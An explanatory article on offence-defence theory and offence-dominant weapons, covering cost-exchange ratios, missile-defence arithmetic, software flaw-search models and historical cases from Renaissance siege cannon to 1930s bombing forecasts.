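# Offence-dominant weapons: when defence costs more than attack

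## What does it mean to say that a weapon favours the attacker?

An offence-dominant weapon is one that costs more to stop than to use. For example, a missile is offence-dominant if it costs $1 million and the country it threatens must spend $3 million to keep it from doing harm. Military writers have made similar claims about bombers, nuclear missiles, poison gas, germ weapons and, in the 2020s, cheap drones, and people who worry about artificial intelligence have adopted the idea. A country that cannot afford to stop a weapon must protect itself in another way, such as deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate.

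The idea belongs to offence-defence theory, a branch of the study of international politics. Its central concept is the offence-defence balance, which is the cost of attacking relative to the cost of defending, for a stated aim, form of conflict and pair of opponents. People often leave these three conditions unstated, which causes much of the confusion in the subject.

### The balance as a ratio

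Discussion usually starts with the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 article on the security dilemma, the trap in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its neighbours less safe. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones 2001), a survey of the field, traces the simplest version of the offence-defence balance to Jervis and a few others. They define it as how much a state has to put into offence to offset what its adversary has put into defence. On this view, changes in technology shift the balance. Cannon shifted it towards the attacker by making it cheaper to attack a castle, which had previously required a long siege or an infantry assault over moat and wall. Because new technology spreads quickly between states, the balance at any moment should be roughly the same for all of them.

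This comparison of spending is easy to confuse with another question that goes by the same name, which is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already own. The owner of a missile standing unprotected on its launch pad has a reason to fire early, whatever an interceptor costs.

Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker would need to seize territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. Suppose the defender has $10 billion worth of troops, guns and fortifications along a border. If the cheapest army able to break through costs $30 billion, the ratio is 3 and the defender has the advantage. If an $8 billion army would be enough, the ratio is 0.8 and the attacker has the advantage. Each pair of states has two ratios, one for each direction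 of attack, because the terrain may favour one side; for example, only one may have mountains. Glaser and Kaufmann also assume that both sides choose their forces and plans as well as they can. Otherwise the ratio would reflect their mistakes as well as the difficulty of attacking.

Writers on air and missile defence tend to invert the fraction. Their cost-exchange ratio is what the defender must spend to offset one unit of the attacker's spending, so a figure above 1 favours the attacker. The ratio is one third for the $30 billion invasion and 3 for the missile in the opening paragraph. Because both conventions are in use, it is worth checking which one a published figure follows.

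Lynn-Jones counts four definitions, and they do not all describe the same thing. One looks only at technology, and another is the version Glaser and Kaufmann prefer. Van Evera's *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998) uses a much broader definition that includes military doctrine, the placing of troops, geography, the popularity of governments and the state of alliances. The military analyst Stephen Biddle puts most of the weight on how skilfully armies use what they have. Suppose two states have identical arsenals, but one is behind a mountain range. They face the same balance if only technology counts, but the state behind the mountains is better off once geography is included. If its neighbour has the better-trained army, Biddle's version may favour the neighbour instead. The technological version is the natural starting point for a question about a single weapon, but, like the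 dyadic version (dyadic meaning "for a given pair"), it needs to specify who is attacking whom, and to do what.

Van Evera notes that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he uses "offense dominant" to mean only that offence is easier than usual. He imagines two neighbours, one with twice the forces of the other, whose positions then reverse. If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to conquer, the reversal hardly matters, because neither neighbour can ever conquer the other. If an attacker needs only one and a half times the defender's strength, the reversal changes which neighbour can conquer the other. A defender still needs fewer forces than an attacker in both cases, so the second is offence-dominant only compared with the first.

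Lynn-Jones finds such usage misleading because the balance is a matter of degree, and he argues that "dominance" should be kept for a very large advantage. A single weapon, unlike a whole war, has a natural threshold, which is the point at which defence costs more than the attack it must offset. A historian who calls a period offence-dominant and an engineer who calls a missile offence-dominant may therefore both be right while making different claims.

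### Taking ground and doing damage

A weapon can cost more to stop than to use even if conquest is nearly always harder than defence, because the two claims concern different aims. Van Evera uses "offence" to mean taking and holding territory, and the ratio that Glaser and Kaufmann propose also concerns territory. A missile fired at a power station does not take or hold territory. The attacker may want to punish, frighten, wear down an economy or force a concession, and for any of these the missile only has to reach its target.

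An army trying to take ground has to cross it in the open, bring up food and fuel, and then stay there, while the defenders shoot from behind cover. The defenders can lose many positions and still win. Preventing damage is much harder, because every weapon that gets through does harm that later successes cannot undo.

Taking territory and causing damage can also require different equipment. The bridges that army engineers carry hurt nobody, but Lynn-Jones, following the political scientist George Quester, treats them as almost unambiguously offensive because their main use is to get an invading force across rivers in enemy country. A long-range drone can burn an oil depot hundreds of kilometres away but cannot occupy a village. The difference between the two aims is greatest with nuclear weapons. A nuclear missile is extremely hard to stop, yet most offence-defence theorists think nuclear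 weapons greatly help the defender, because a state that can destroy its conqueror in retaliation is not worth conquering. A claim that a weapon is offence-dominant is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the attacker's aim.

A defender can limit damage through active or passive defence. Active defence destroys or diverts the weapon on its way, for example with an interceptor, a missile that hits the incoming one or explodes beside it. Passive defence reduces the harm from a weapon that arrives. Examples include shelters, gas masks, vaccines and not keeping everything in one place.

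The cost of an active defence, such as interceptors, rises with the number of weapons the attacker sends, whereas the cost of a passive defence, such as shelters, rises with the number of things worth sheltering. The economist Schelling (1967), in *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs*, relies on a similar distinction in an example about missile bases. If a new threat works against the base, and smoke screens, police dogs or duplicate generators at each base will counter it, the owner pays per base, however many missiles are there. By the same logic, an attacker who doubles a stock of cheap weapons may double the cost of an active defence without raising the cost of a passive one, as long as the shelters hold.

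### What a comparison of prices leaves out

Suppose an attacker fires a $40,000 weapon at a target worth $50 million. Without any defence, half of such weapons destroy the target. The defender has a $1 million interceptor, which we assume for now never misses. A journalist who compared only the prices of the two weapons would report that the defender is losing by 25 to 1.

The defender should fire, because firing costs $1 million and prevents an average loss of $25 million, half the value of the target. The $40,000 does not affect the decision.

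If the attacker now buys 200 more weapons for $8 million, the defender must spend $200 million to meet each with an interceptor. The ratio is still 25 to 1, but now it matters, because the attacker can repeat the purchase next year and the defender has to decide whether to follow. Whether the interceptors are worth buying also depends on what the weapons threaten. If they threaten 200 separate targets worth $50 million each, the average loss without interceptors would be $5 billion, and $200 million is a good price for preventing it. If they all threaten the same target, the defender would be spending $200 million to save something worth $50 million, and would do better to lose the target and replace it.

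The level of protection matters just as much, because interceptors sometimes miss. Analysts call the share of attacking weapons that get past the defence its leakage. Suppose each interceptor works 80 per cent of the time, one miss does not make another more likely, and the defender may fire several at each incoming weapon.

| Interceptors fired at each weapon | Leakage | Defender's cost | Cost-exchange ratio | Average loss that the last interceptor prevents |
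|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $1 million | 25 | $20 million |
| 2 | 4% | $2 million | 50 | $4 million |
| 3 | 0.8% | $3 million | 75 | $0.8 million |

For a $50 million target, the defender should stop at two interceptors, because the third costs $1 million and prevents an average loss of only $800,000. For a $5 billion target, the third interceptor prevents an average loss of $80 million, and it is worth adding more until there are five, at a cost-exchange ratio of 125. So the more valuable the target, the worse the ratio a sensible defender will accept. A bad ratio may mean that the defence is failing or only that the target is valuable, and the ratio alone is not enough to tell which. Anyone who calls a weapon offence-dominant "at 25 to 1" also needs to specify how much leakage the defender will accept.

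The cost ratio also depends on what the price includes. The figures of $40,000 for the weapon and $1 million for the interceptor are marginal costs, the cost of one more unit. The defender also needs radar, launchers and trained crews. If these cost $500 million and there are 100 interceptors, the average cost per shot is $6 million. If the attacker spends $20 million on a workshop and trucks to produce 1,000 weapons, the average cost per weapon is $60,000. The ratio is then 100 to 1 by average cost, four times worse for the defender than by marginal cost. Both ratios are correct, but they suit different decisions. A government deciding whether to build a defence at all has to consider the total cost. If it already owns the radar and wants to know what happens when its opponent builds more weapons, marginal cost is the right measure.

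Marginal cost can also jump. An attack with more weapons at once than the defence can engage is called saturation. A defender who fears saturation may find the next interceptor useless without a second $500 million set of radar and launchers. How the balance shifts as both sides keep spending is a separate problem, which the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe have studied with a formal model.

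Finally, the two sides have different budgets. If the attacker's whole military budget is $800 million, the $8 million it spends on 200 weapons is 1 per cent of it. If the defender's is $100 billion, the $200 million it spends on interceptors is 0.2 per cent. The defender then spends 25 times as much as the attacker, but a smaller share of its budget.

### Schelling on the enemy's costs

Schelling shows why shares of the budget are not the correct measure. His paper began with a remark by a fellow economist, Frederic Scherer, who could not see the logic of comparing one's own costs with the enemy's. Schelling set out to defend the comparison and found it less simple than he had supposed.

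He reports that people had asked him whether he would buy a $100 nylon vest to protect himself from a five-cent bullet. The vest costs 2,000 times as much as the bullet, but anyone who values his life will buy it. He thinks the example applies the cost criterion backwards, because it is the gunman who should compare the prices when deciding whether to buy a bullet that a vest can nullify. If vests are cheap, the gunman has wasted his five cents. If they are expensive, he has made a splendid investment, because he has imposed a large cost on somebody else even though he hasn't killed anyone. Cost-exchange ratios therefore mostly help in judging whether an attacker should build a weapon and where an arms competition is heading. They are a poor guide to whether a defender should shoot down an incoming missile.

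Schelling argues that imposing a cost on the enemy counts as a gain because the enemy can't spend the same money elsewhere. Costs are shorthand for what happens on the other battlefields. Comparing the two sides' costs therefore requires an "exchange rate", and he sees no reason to expect currency markets or percentages of national income to supply it. The right unit is what the money would have bought elsewhere in the same contest. If leaders can pass the cost of a fuel shortage on to civilians whose comfort means nothing to them, the shortage has done no military harm, however large that cost is.

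Even this works only in a zero-sum contest, in which one side's loss always equals the other's gain. War is rarely like that, since both sides would usually prefer to avoid some outcomes. Schelling illustrates this with hypothetical prices. An enemy intends to buy 100 missiles at $1 each. An attack would destroy half of them, leaving the 50 he wants for retaliation. He could instead buy 50 fully protected missiles at $2.20 each, but they would cost $110 rather than $100, so he buys the unprotected ones.

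Then his opponent invents a device that raises the losses from one half to three quarters. To keep 50 survivors he would now need 200 of the old missiles, so he switches to 50 protected ones for $110, only $10 more than before. The switch also halves the number of missiles he could use in a surprise attack, which may be worth far more to his opponent than the $10.

A small change in prices reverses the result. Suppose a buyer can also choose a flimsy missile, and an attack would destroy three quarters of these with or without the new device. At 53 cents each, he buys 200 of them for $106, because that is cheaper than the protected kind, and this doubles his force for a surprise attack. At 57 cents he goes back to the 50 protected missiles. The buyer's spending changes by only a few dollars, but the other side faces either a much safer opponent or a much more dangerous one, and no adjustment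 of the exchange rate will make his costs measure the other side's gains.

An attacker may build a weapon to make the enemy waste money on defence. Schelling cites Burton Klein's study of the German war economy, according to which up to a third of German military production went into active defence against air attack at the height of the Allied bombing. But a weapon diverts spending this way only if the defence against it is worth buying. If stopping the weapon is far too expensive, the enemy will not try, and will spend the money on other things, such as tanks. An attacker who wants to drain the enemy's budget should therefore hope that defence is affordable but still expensive. The most offence-dominant weapon of all might cause no defensive spending, in which case its value to its owner would have to come from the damage it does or threatens to do.

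### Is the concept too vague, and can anyone measure it?

Some scholars have concluded that the concept is not worth keeping because it requires so many things to be specified. Jack Levy, a political scientist, argued in 1984 that the offence-defence balance was too vague and covered too much to be useful for theory. The four definitions in use are some evidence for his view. The widest, Van Evera's, has drawn the harshest criticism. Richard Betts called it a "gross megavariable" because it mixes the balance up with the relative power of the states concerned.

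Judging so many factors together leads to odd results. According to Van Evera, before the Second World War Germany overrated the diplomatic opportunities for attack, while other powers overrated the military strength of defence. He treated these errors as cancelling each other out, and so recorded the beliefs of the period as close to reality. Lynn-Jones objects that virtually all of those beliefs were mistaken.

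Glaser and Kaufmann answer the charge of vagueness by offering one definition, the ratio of the attacker's necessary costs to the defender's. They exclude factors that others had included, such as the skill of the armies and the total resources of the states. Earlier writers used the word inconsistently, but Glaser and Kaufmann show that the fault lay in the usage and that a writer can fix it by defining terms.

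The other complaint is that nobody can measure the balance even when it is clearly defined. Glaser and Kaufmann reply that critics have exaggerated the difficulty. As Lynn-Jones describes their procedure, they start with a defender that has a given level of forces and estimate what an attacker would have to spend to mount a successful offensive. Military analysts routinely do something similar when they compare two armies in a particular campaign. John Mearsheimer, a leading critic of offence-defence theory, does much the same when he works out whether one state could overrun another in a rapid armoured attack.

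Lynn-Jones thinks a precise figure for technology in general is probably out of reach, but he compares the problem to measuring inflation or the fuel economy of cars. The official figures for both rest on arbitrary conditions, a fixed basket of goods or a standard test drive, but people still find them useful for comparing one year with the next. He sketches a similar test for weapons. Each year, at the US Army's training centre in California, a defending commander would get a fixed sum to spend on any troops and conventional weapons at current prices. An attacking commander would get more and more money until the attack succeeded in a set share of trials, say 70 or 90 per cent. The sum the attacker needed would be that year's figure, and a high figure would mean that defence was strong. Such a test could show a trend, but it could not recover the balance of 1914 or the generals' beliefs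 about it at the time, and historians often want to explain such beliefs.

The ratio used in reply to the critics applies to one pair of states and one military plan, so it cannot support sweeping statements about an age of offence or an age of defence. Lynn-Jones therefore expects it to explain relations between particular pairs of states better than the broad pattern of war and peace. Critics have also complained that the ratio still indirectly includes power and skill. The dispute continues, and Blagden (2021) opens *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* by asking whether there is a meaningful balance that affects how likely and how severe wars are.

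That is a question about the causes of war, but assessing a claim about one weapon requires much less information. Analysts can find the prices of a missile and an interceptor, or at least estimate them from budgets, and can specify what is being defended and how much damage would be tolerable. It is harder to predict how many of the missiles will get through.

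## Under what conditions does defence cost more than attack?

Even a defender with excellent equipment will pay far more than the attacker if it has too many places to guard, or if a single failure would be a disaster. Several conditions of this kind make defence expensive. Any one may be enough, but the weapons that people most often call offence-dominant tend to meet several. The attacks considered here aim to do damage, except in one example, about an army breaking through a front.

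### Many places to guard

An attacker can pick one target, while the defender has to protect all of them. Suppose a country has 50 power stations, its enemy has ten missiles, and it takes 20 interceptors to stop ten missiles. If an interceptor can protect only the station beside it, the country needs 1,000 interceptors, and 980 of them will sit idle during an attack on one station.

The cost of defence depends on how quickly the defender can move interceptors to the sites under attack. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, considers an attack on Japan by 100 North Korean missiles, with four interceptors for each missile and four sites to cover the country. If North Korea could launch all 100 at once against any one site, each site would need 400 interceptors, or 1,600 in total. Wilkening's total is only 520, because he assumes that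 North Korea has enough mobile launchers to fire a tenth of its missiles in a day and that the defenders can restock a site within a day. Each site then needs its own 40 interceptors for the first day, and all four can share the other 360, which are sent to whichever sites are attacked.

In software, the defender does not know where the weak points are. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson imagined a large program with a million bugs, each so obscure that a tester would need a billion hours on average to find it. Paddy, who wants to break into an army computer, can spend 1,000 hours a year on testing. Brian, who protects the computer, can spend 10 million. Paddy can expect to find one bug in his first year. Brian finds thousands, but Paddy's bug is probably not among them. Anderson puts the chance that it is at 10 per cent, but his figures imply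 1 per cent, which strengthens his case. Even if only one bug in 100 is useful for a break-in, Paddy can offset the lower odds by recruiting 100 helpers, and together they still do only a hundredth as much testing as Brian.

Defence is also expensive when only a small share of its weapons can be in range of an attack at any one time. Interceptors in low orbit could hit a long-range missile during the few minutes when its engines are burning, but they cannot stay above the launch site as they circle the Earth. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates that the United States would need at least 400 of them to be sure of having one in range of a single liquid-fuelled North Korean missile, even if it left Alaska and some northern cities unprotected. Four missiles launched almost together would require about 1,600. The attacker chooses the timing, and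 400 would be enough only if the launches were more than about 200 seconds apart, which would give other interceptors time to move into place.

### When one leak is too many

In the summer of 1944 Germany launched about 8,000 V-1s, small pilotless jet bombs, at England. According to Time's *The Score for Robots*, about 2,300 reached their targets and 5,817 people died, roughly 2.5 for each bomb that arrived. People at the time considered the defence effective, and on its best day it shot down 97 of 101 bombs. *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) points out that if the four that reached London that day had been atomic bombs, the survivors would not have considered the record good.

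Wilkening's model shows how demanding such a standard is. Suppose a defender faces 100 nuclear warheads and wants a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all. If the defence stops each warhead with probability *p*, independently of the others, it stops all 100 with probability *p*¹⁰⁰. For this to equal 0.9, *p* must be about 0.999. If *p* is 0.99, the chance of stopping all 100 is only 37 per cent.

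Suppose each interceptor works 70 per cent of the time, again independently. If the defender fires *n* interceptors at a warhead, they all miss with probability 0.3ⁿ.

| Interceptors per warhead | Total interceptors | Chance of stopping a given warhead | Average number of warheads that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70% | 30 | practically zero |
| 2 | 200 | 91% | 9 | 0.01% |
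| 3 | 300 | 97.3% | 2.7 | 6% |
| 4 | 400 | 99.2% | 0.8 | 44% |
| 5 | 500 | 99.76% | 0.24 | 78% |
| 6 | 600 | 99.93% | 0.07 | 93% |

Five interceptors per warhead are too few, so the defender needs six, or 600 in total. The first 100 interceptors stop 70 warheads on average, while the last 100 stop about a sixth of one warhead. American analysts found the same steep rise when they estimated the cost of damage limitation in 1964.

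The defender can save interceptors by firing some, checking which warheads survive, and firing the rest only at those. With two shots at every warhead and four more at each survivor, the average number of interceptors fired falls from 600 to about 236, with the same protection. But waiting for the first result takes time, so each site can protect only a smaller area. Wilkening calculates that the United States would need four to nine sites for this method, compared with one if it launched all the interceptors together. He concludes that the method probably would not be worthwhile for a small national defence.

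### Decoys and shared failures

Cheap decoys make defence much more expensive. Above the atmosphere, no air slows light objects down, so an aluminium-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. If the attacker sends nine balloons with each of 100 warheads and the defender cannot tell balloons from warheads, the defender has 1,000 objects to shoot at and needs 6,000 interceptors, at six per object. If a balloon costs $100,000 and an interceptor $10 million, each balloon adds $60 million to the cost of the defence, a cost-exchange ratio of 600.

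Better sensors reduce the number of targets but can mistake warheads for balloons. Suppose they correctly reject 80 per cent of the balloons but also reject 1 per cent of the warheads. The defender now faces about 279 apparent warheads and needs fewer than 1,700 interceptors. But on average one real warhead gets through without being shot at, and the chance of stopping all 100 cannot exceed 37 per cent, however many interceptors the defender buys.

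According to the American Physical Society, the air strips balloons away from a falling warhead only in about the last ten seconds of its flight. A defence that waits until then can protect only a small area around each battery, so it needs many batteries.

The calculation in the table assumes that when one interceptor misses, the next still has a 70 per cent chance of hitting. It therefore ignores failures that interceptors share, such as a sensor error that makes every shot at a warhead miss. Suppose instead that the 30 per cent failure rate reflects uncertainty about a single design flaw, so that either all the interceptors work or none does. One interceptor per warhead then gives a 70 per cent chance of stopping all 100 warheads, which is far better than in the table. Adding 500 more interceptors, to make six per warhead, would not raise that chance.

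Test results may not show whether misses are independent or share a cause. American interceptors designed to protect the country from long-range missiles hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests from 1999 onwards. At that rate, four interceptors would stop a warhead about 96 per cent of the time if misses were independent. The American Physical Society warns that additional interceptors will not help if the misses come from a common design flaw or an inability to pick out the warhead. It also notes that the tests took place under scripted conditions, so even the success rate of a single shot in war is uncertain.

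One remedy is a second layer of defence with its own sensors and interceptors. Wilkening calculates that two layers, each stopping 97 per cent of warheads, would together stop about 99.9 per cent, enough to meet the standard of a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 100 warheads. This assumes that the layers fail for different reasons, and he notes that there are few ways to test that under realistic wartime conditions.

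### Spread, delay and hidden attackers

Some kinds of harm spread by themselves after the weapon arrives. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. If each infected computer infects three more, a single infection leads to 59,049 new ones at the tenth step. Contagious diseases spread in a similar way. The attacker pays only for the first infection, while the defender may have to clean up thousands. But the defender does not have to stop every copy. If more than two thirds of the computers are immune, each infection leads on average to less than one more, and the outbreak dies out.

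The defender is also at a disadvantage when a countermeasure takes longer to develop than the weapon. If a weapon takes two years to build and the countermeasure takes ten, the defender is exposed for eight years, even if the countermeasure turns out to be cheap. By then the attacker may have changed the weapon, so the defender has to design for weapons that do not exist yet. For example, the American Physical Society expects the orbiting interceptors to take a decade or more to design and build. It considers 400 of them necessary to intercept one liquid-fuelled missile that burns for 289 seconds. North Korea has since tested a solid-fuelled missile that burns for only about 170 seconds, and intercepting one of those would take at least 1,600.

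The delay can also work against the attacker. The United States and Britain spent years developing ways to get past the fairly simple radars that protected Moscow from missiles. Wilkening thinks the attacker frequently gets to adapt last, but that a rich defender might stay ahead of a poor attacker by continuing to improve its system.

Finally, a defender may not know who the attacker is. Deterrence can be a cheap substitute for defence, but a defender cannot threaten to retaliate against an unknown enemy, and so has to stop attacks or put up with them. Anderson compares attacks on computers to piracy in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when many European governments used pirates against their rivals. The great powers could deny pirates safe haven without guarding every merchant ship, and Anderson writes that piracy was too easy until they agreed to do so.

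### What happens when both sides spend more

Whether a defender in a bad position can spend its way out depends partly on how much attack spending it takes to offset each dollar of defence as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that this ratio often changes. If $3 million of attack offsets $1 million of defence, $6 million may not offset $2 million. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because the attacker can walk round it. Completing the wall doubles its cost but makes it far more than twice as effective.

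A contest success function is a formula, *F*(*A*, *D*), for how well an attacker can expect to do in a conflict when the attacker invests *A* and the defender invests *D*. It can be used to measure the offence-defence balance in two ways, by how well the attacker does at a given ratio of investments or by the ratio the attacker needs for a given degree of success. Either measure may change as both sides invest more.

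One of their examples concerns software with *N* flaws. The attacker and the defender search for flaws independently, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until there are none left to find. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The number of unpatched flaws that the attacker can expect to end up with is

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender missed. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows.

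| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Unpatched flaws the attacker expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When attacker and defender put little effort into searching for flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. With enough searching, the defender finds nearly all the flaws, leaving few that only the attacker finds.

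The formula also gives a cost-exchange ratio, which is the defender's effort divided by the attacker's. Suppose the attacker puts in just enough effort to expect one unpatched flaw. When the defender's effort is 5, the attacker needs 2, so the ratio is 2.5. When the defender's effort is 8, the attacker needs 5, and the ratio is 1.6. A ninth unit of defence doubles the attacker's required effort to 10, and the ratio falls to 0.9. A defender who stopped at 5 because of the high ratio would not reach the point where defence takes less effort than attack.

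Ground invasions, which aim to take territory, follow the same pattern. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, a front has ten points, each with room for only one unit of force per side. The attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through at a point. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly. If each side has 2 units, the attacker sends one to each of two points, where the defender has only 0.2. The attacker loses 0.4 at each point, and 1.2 units break through in total. If each side has 4 units, only 0.8 break through, and with 5 units none do. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the German invasion of France in 1940 might have gone worse for Germany if both sides had had twice the resources. The Maginot Line, France's chain of border fortifications, did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost.

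They list four conditions that are jointly enough to produce this pattern:

- Full protection of any one point defeats an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully protect every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can exploit a gap.
- A success at one point is enough to matter, but an attacker who fails at every point achieves nothing.

Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence can meet the second condition. They consider a warship that fires *D* interceptors at *A* incoming missiles. If each interceptor works with probability *P*, and a missile that gets past the interceptors hits the ship with probability *Q*, the expected number of hits is *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*). If *P* is 0.7, *Q* is 1 and the ship fires two interceptors for each missile, 10 missiles produce 0.9 hits on average, 100 produce 9, and 1,000 produce 90. More investment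 on both sides always helps the attacker. The defender could reverse this only by surrounding the ship with interceptors so densely that nothing could pass, but the interceptors would probably interfere with one another before reaching that density.

Defensive drones might form such a wall because, unlike interceptor missiles, they can hover in one area, coordinate their movements and attack several enemy drones in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think it plausible, but far from certain, that very large swarms would eventually favour the defender. Their argument is weaker if guns, rather than drones, do most of the defending.

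The model has only one round, so it leaves out reinforcements, repeated attacks and new flaws. Leaving out new flaws matters a great deal for software, because programmers keep adding code. If an update adds two flaws every month, a defender who has found all ten original ones still has to keep searching. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the pattern to hold in a model with several rounds, but they had not explored this in depth. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) accounts for the time it takes to find and repair flaws, and lets the defender spend enough to deter the attacker altogether. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from data on real attacks.

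The software example also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use the same tools and find the same flaws in the same order, the attacker gains nothing when their efforts are equal, however large those efforts are. A shorter article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), adds that growth in numbers is easier to analyse than the arrival of a new kind of weapon. A new weapon may require new tactics, which both sides learn partly by trial and error.

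*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes the more practical objection that the result is relevant only if companies invest in defence. If the attacker's effort rises to 10 while the defender's stays at 2, the attacker can expect eight unpatched flaws. Even governments have reasons to neglect defence. Anderson notes that an intelligence agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can report it to protect its own citizens, or keep it secret and use it to spy on foreigners. The agency gets credit for successful spying, while its superiors may never learn of the attacks that a repair would have prevented.

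### When defence is cheap

Defence takes less work when there are few points to cover. A defender cannot find a million bugs, but could check a small piece of code thoroughly. Anderson suggested making the part of a system that its security depends on small enough to check this way. He doubted that software companies would do it soon, because it would make their systems harder for developers to write programs for.

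Defence also costs less when the defender can tolerate some missiles getting through. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. About half failed on their own, and about ten of the rest struck their targets. These were mainly air bases, which are hard to damage with conventional explosives, and the attack did little harm. In the table of interceptors above, a defender who can accept an average of nine arrivals needs 200 interceptors rather than 600.

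The third favourable condition is that one measure works against many attacks at once. Anderson's example is a common programming error called a stack overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. A compiler is the software that turns a programmer's text into a working program. If half of the dangerous bugs are stack overflows, a new compiler might remove all of these, and Brian would no longer have to find them one at a time.

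Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, criticises the saying that attackers have to be right only once. Even when software has many flaws, dividing a system into compartments can force an attacker to find a chain of them. If the chance of finding a usable flaw in each of three compartments is one in five, and the three are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is less than 1 per cent. Gaynor argues that defenders win when breaking in costs more than it earns, even if it remains possible. This standard works well against thieves, who can look for an easier victim, but less well against a government that wants one particular secret and does not need to make a profit.

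## What became of earlier weapons that were said to be unstoppable?

Siege cannon, the bombers of the 1930s and the German flying bomb of 1944 all had a reputation for getting past any defence. Defenders found some way to counter each, though not always cheaply. The flying bomb is the only one of the three with a wartime account of what both sides spent. Attackers used cannon to capture the town behind the wall, but used bombers and flying bombs to do damage.

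### Cannon and the angled fortress

The high stone walls of a medieval castle kept out men on ladders, but their height was a weakness against cannon. Gunners could break a wall near its foot, and the masonry above would collapse into a ramp for the infantry.

In 1494 Charles VIII of France took an army with mobile artillery into Italy and reached Naples within months. The Florentine historian Francesco Guicciardini wrote that the French guns did as much in a few hours as Italian guns had done in as many days. Guicciardini was eleven during the invasion, and historians have quoted him so often that his account may carry more weight than it should. Still, the guns were plainly a new threat to Italian walls. They were also expensive. Hammes (2021), in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, points out that states first needed the political and economic means to produce and supply cannon,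 which favoured kings over minor lords.

Italian engineers responded to cannon by building low, thick walls. A rampart of packed earth absorbs cannonballs that would shatter stone, and a deep ditch in front hides most of the rampart from the besieger's guns. The engineers also replaced round towers, because defenders on the neighbouring walls could not hit a patch of ground at the foot of each tower. In their place they built bastions, projecting platforms shaped like arrowheads, so that guns in each bastion could sweep the ground in front of the next. Detached works beyond the ditch made besiegers start digging further away. By the seventeenth century, systems of this kind surrounded many European towns and reached far into the countryside.

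Some 70 years of intermittent war followed the quick campaign of 1494 (*Scholarly study of war in 16th century*, The Christian Science Monitor). Fortresses were only one reason the fighting lasted so long, since Spain and at times the Ottoman Empire also joined in. But the siege of Siena shows how slow war could become. The Sienese expelled a Spanish garrison in 1552 and strengthened their defences with French help. The emperor Charles V besieged the city in 1554 and had to pay and feed an army for more than a year before taking it in April 1555. Welsh's *The cruel siege of Siena* attributes the city's fall to hunger and terror, after guns had failed.

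The historian Judith Hook argued in 1977 that the republic of Siena ruined itself with an ambitious programme of modern fortification and so helped to bring about its own end. Pessina is more cautious, because nobody had studied Siena's military organisation in those years as a whole, and scholars had mostly repeated a poor opinion of it from the nineteenth century. If Hook is right, the fortifications were a bad purchase for a small state, even though they worked against cannon. Large monarchies could bear such costs more easily. Rabà, in *Technological Innovation and Search for Consensus*, finds support in the Italian wars of 1521 to 1559 for the historian Geoffrey Parker's thesis of a "military revolution", in which new fortifications and larger armies made war far more expensive.

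### The bomber that would always get through

Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister then in the cabinet, made the best-known claim of this kind during a House of Commons debate on disarmament. He said that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from bombing, and that "the bomber will always get through" (Baldwin, 1932, *A Fear for the Future*).

Baldwin's reason, which people quote less often, was that fighters defending a city have to search the air above it. He asked his listeners to imagine 100 cubic miles of cloud and fog. With bombers at 20,000 feet, that volume would cover a square about five miles on each side. A bomber flying at 150 miles an hour would cross the square in about two minutes, and the defending pilots would have to spot it by eye. Baldwin concluded that the only defence was to kill more women and children, more quickly, than the enemy did.

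British planners had already estimated how many casualties bombing would cause. Richard Titmuss's official history of wartime social policy, in the chapter *The Expected Consequences*, traces their estimates to a rule of 50 casualties per ton of bombs, which the Air Staff adopted in 1924 and based on the German raids of 1917 and 1918. As estimates of German air strength rose, officials multiplied the new tonnage by 50, and by 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the 50 came from. That year a government committee assumed 600,000 dead and 1.2 million injured in 60 days. The Home Office expected to need mass burials, because coffins would take 20 million square feet of timber a month. In 1938, reports of 3,000 casualties from 42 tons of bombs in Barcelona led one department to raise the figure to 72 per ton.

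About 60,000 British civilians died from enemy attack in the whole war. The 1937 forecast was too high mainly because it overestimated the casualties per ton of bombs, rather than because of air defences. It assumed 50 casualties per ton, which implies 36,000 tons of bombs. According to *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter of the same history, the Germans dropped about 71,000 metric tons on the United Kingdom during the war, 57,000 of them by the end of 1941. This was about twice the assumed weight, though dropped over years rather than weeks, and it killed a tenth as many people as forecast. In large cities the true rate was 15 to 20 casualties per ton. Titmuss attributes the difference partly to protective measures, including shelters and evacuation, and partly to officials who had accepted thin evidence without questioning it. The officials had also underestimated the damage to homes.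 The raids had made about 2.25 million people homeless by June 1941.

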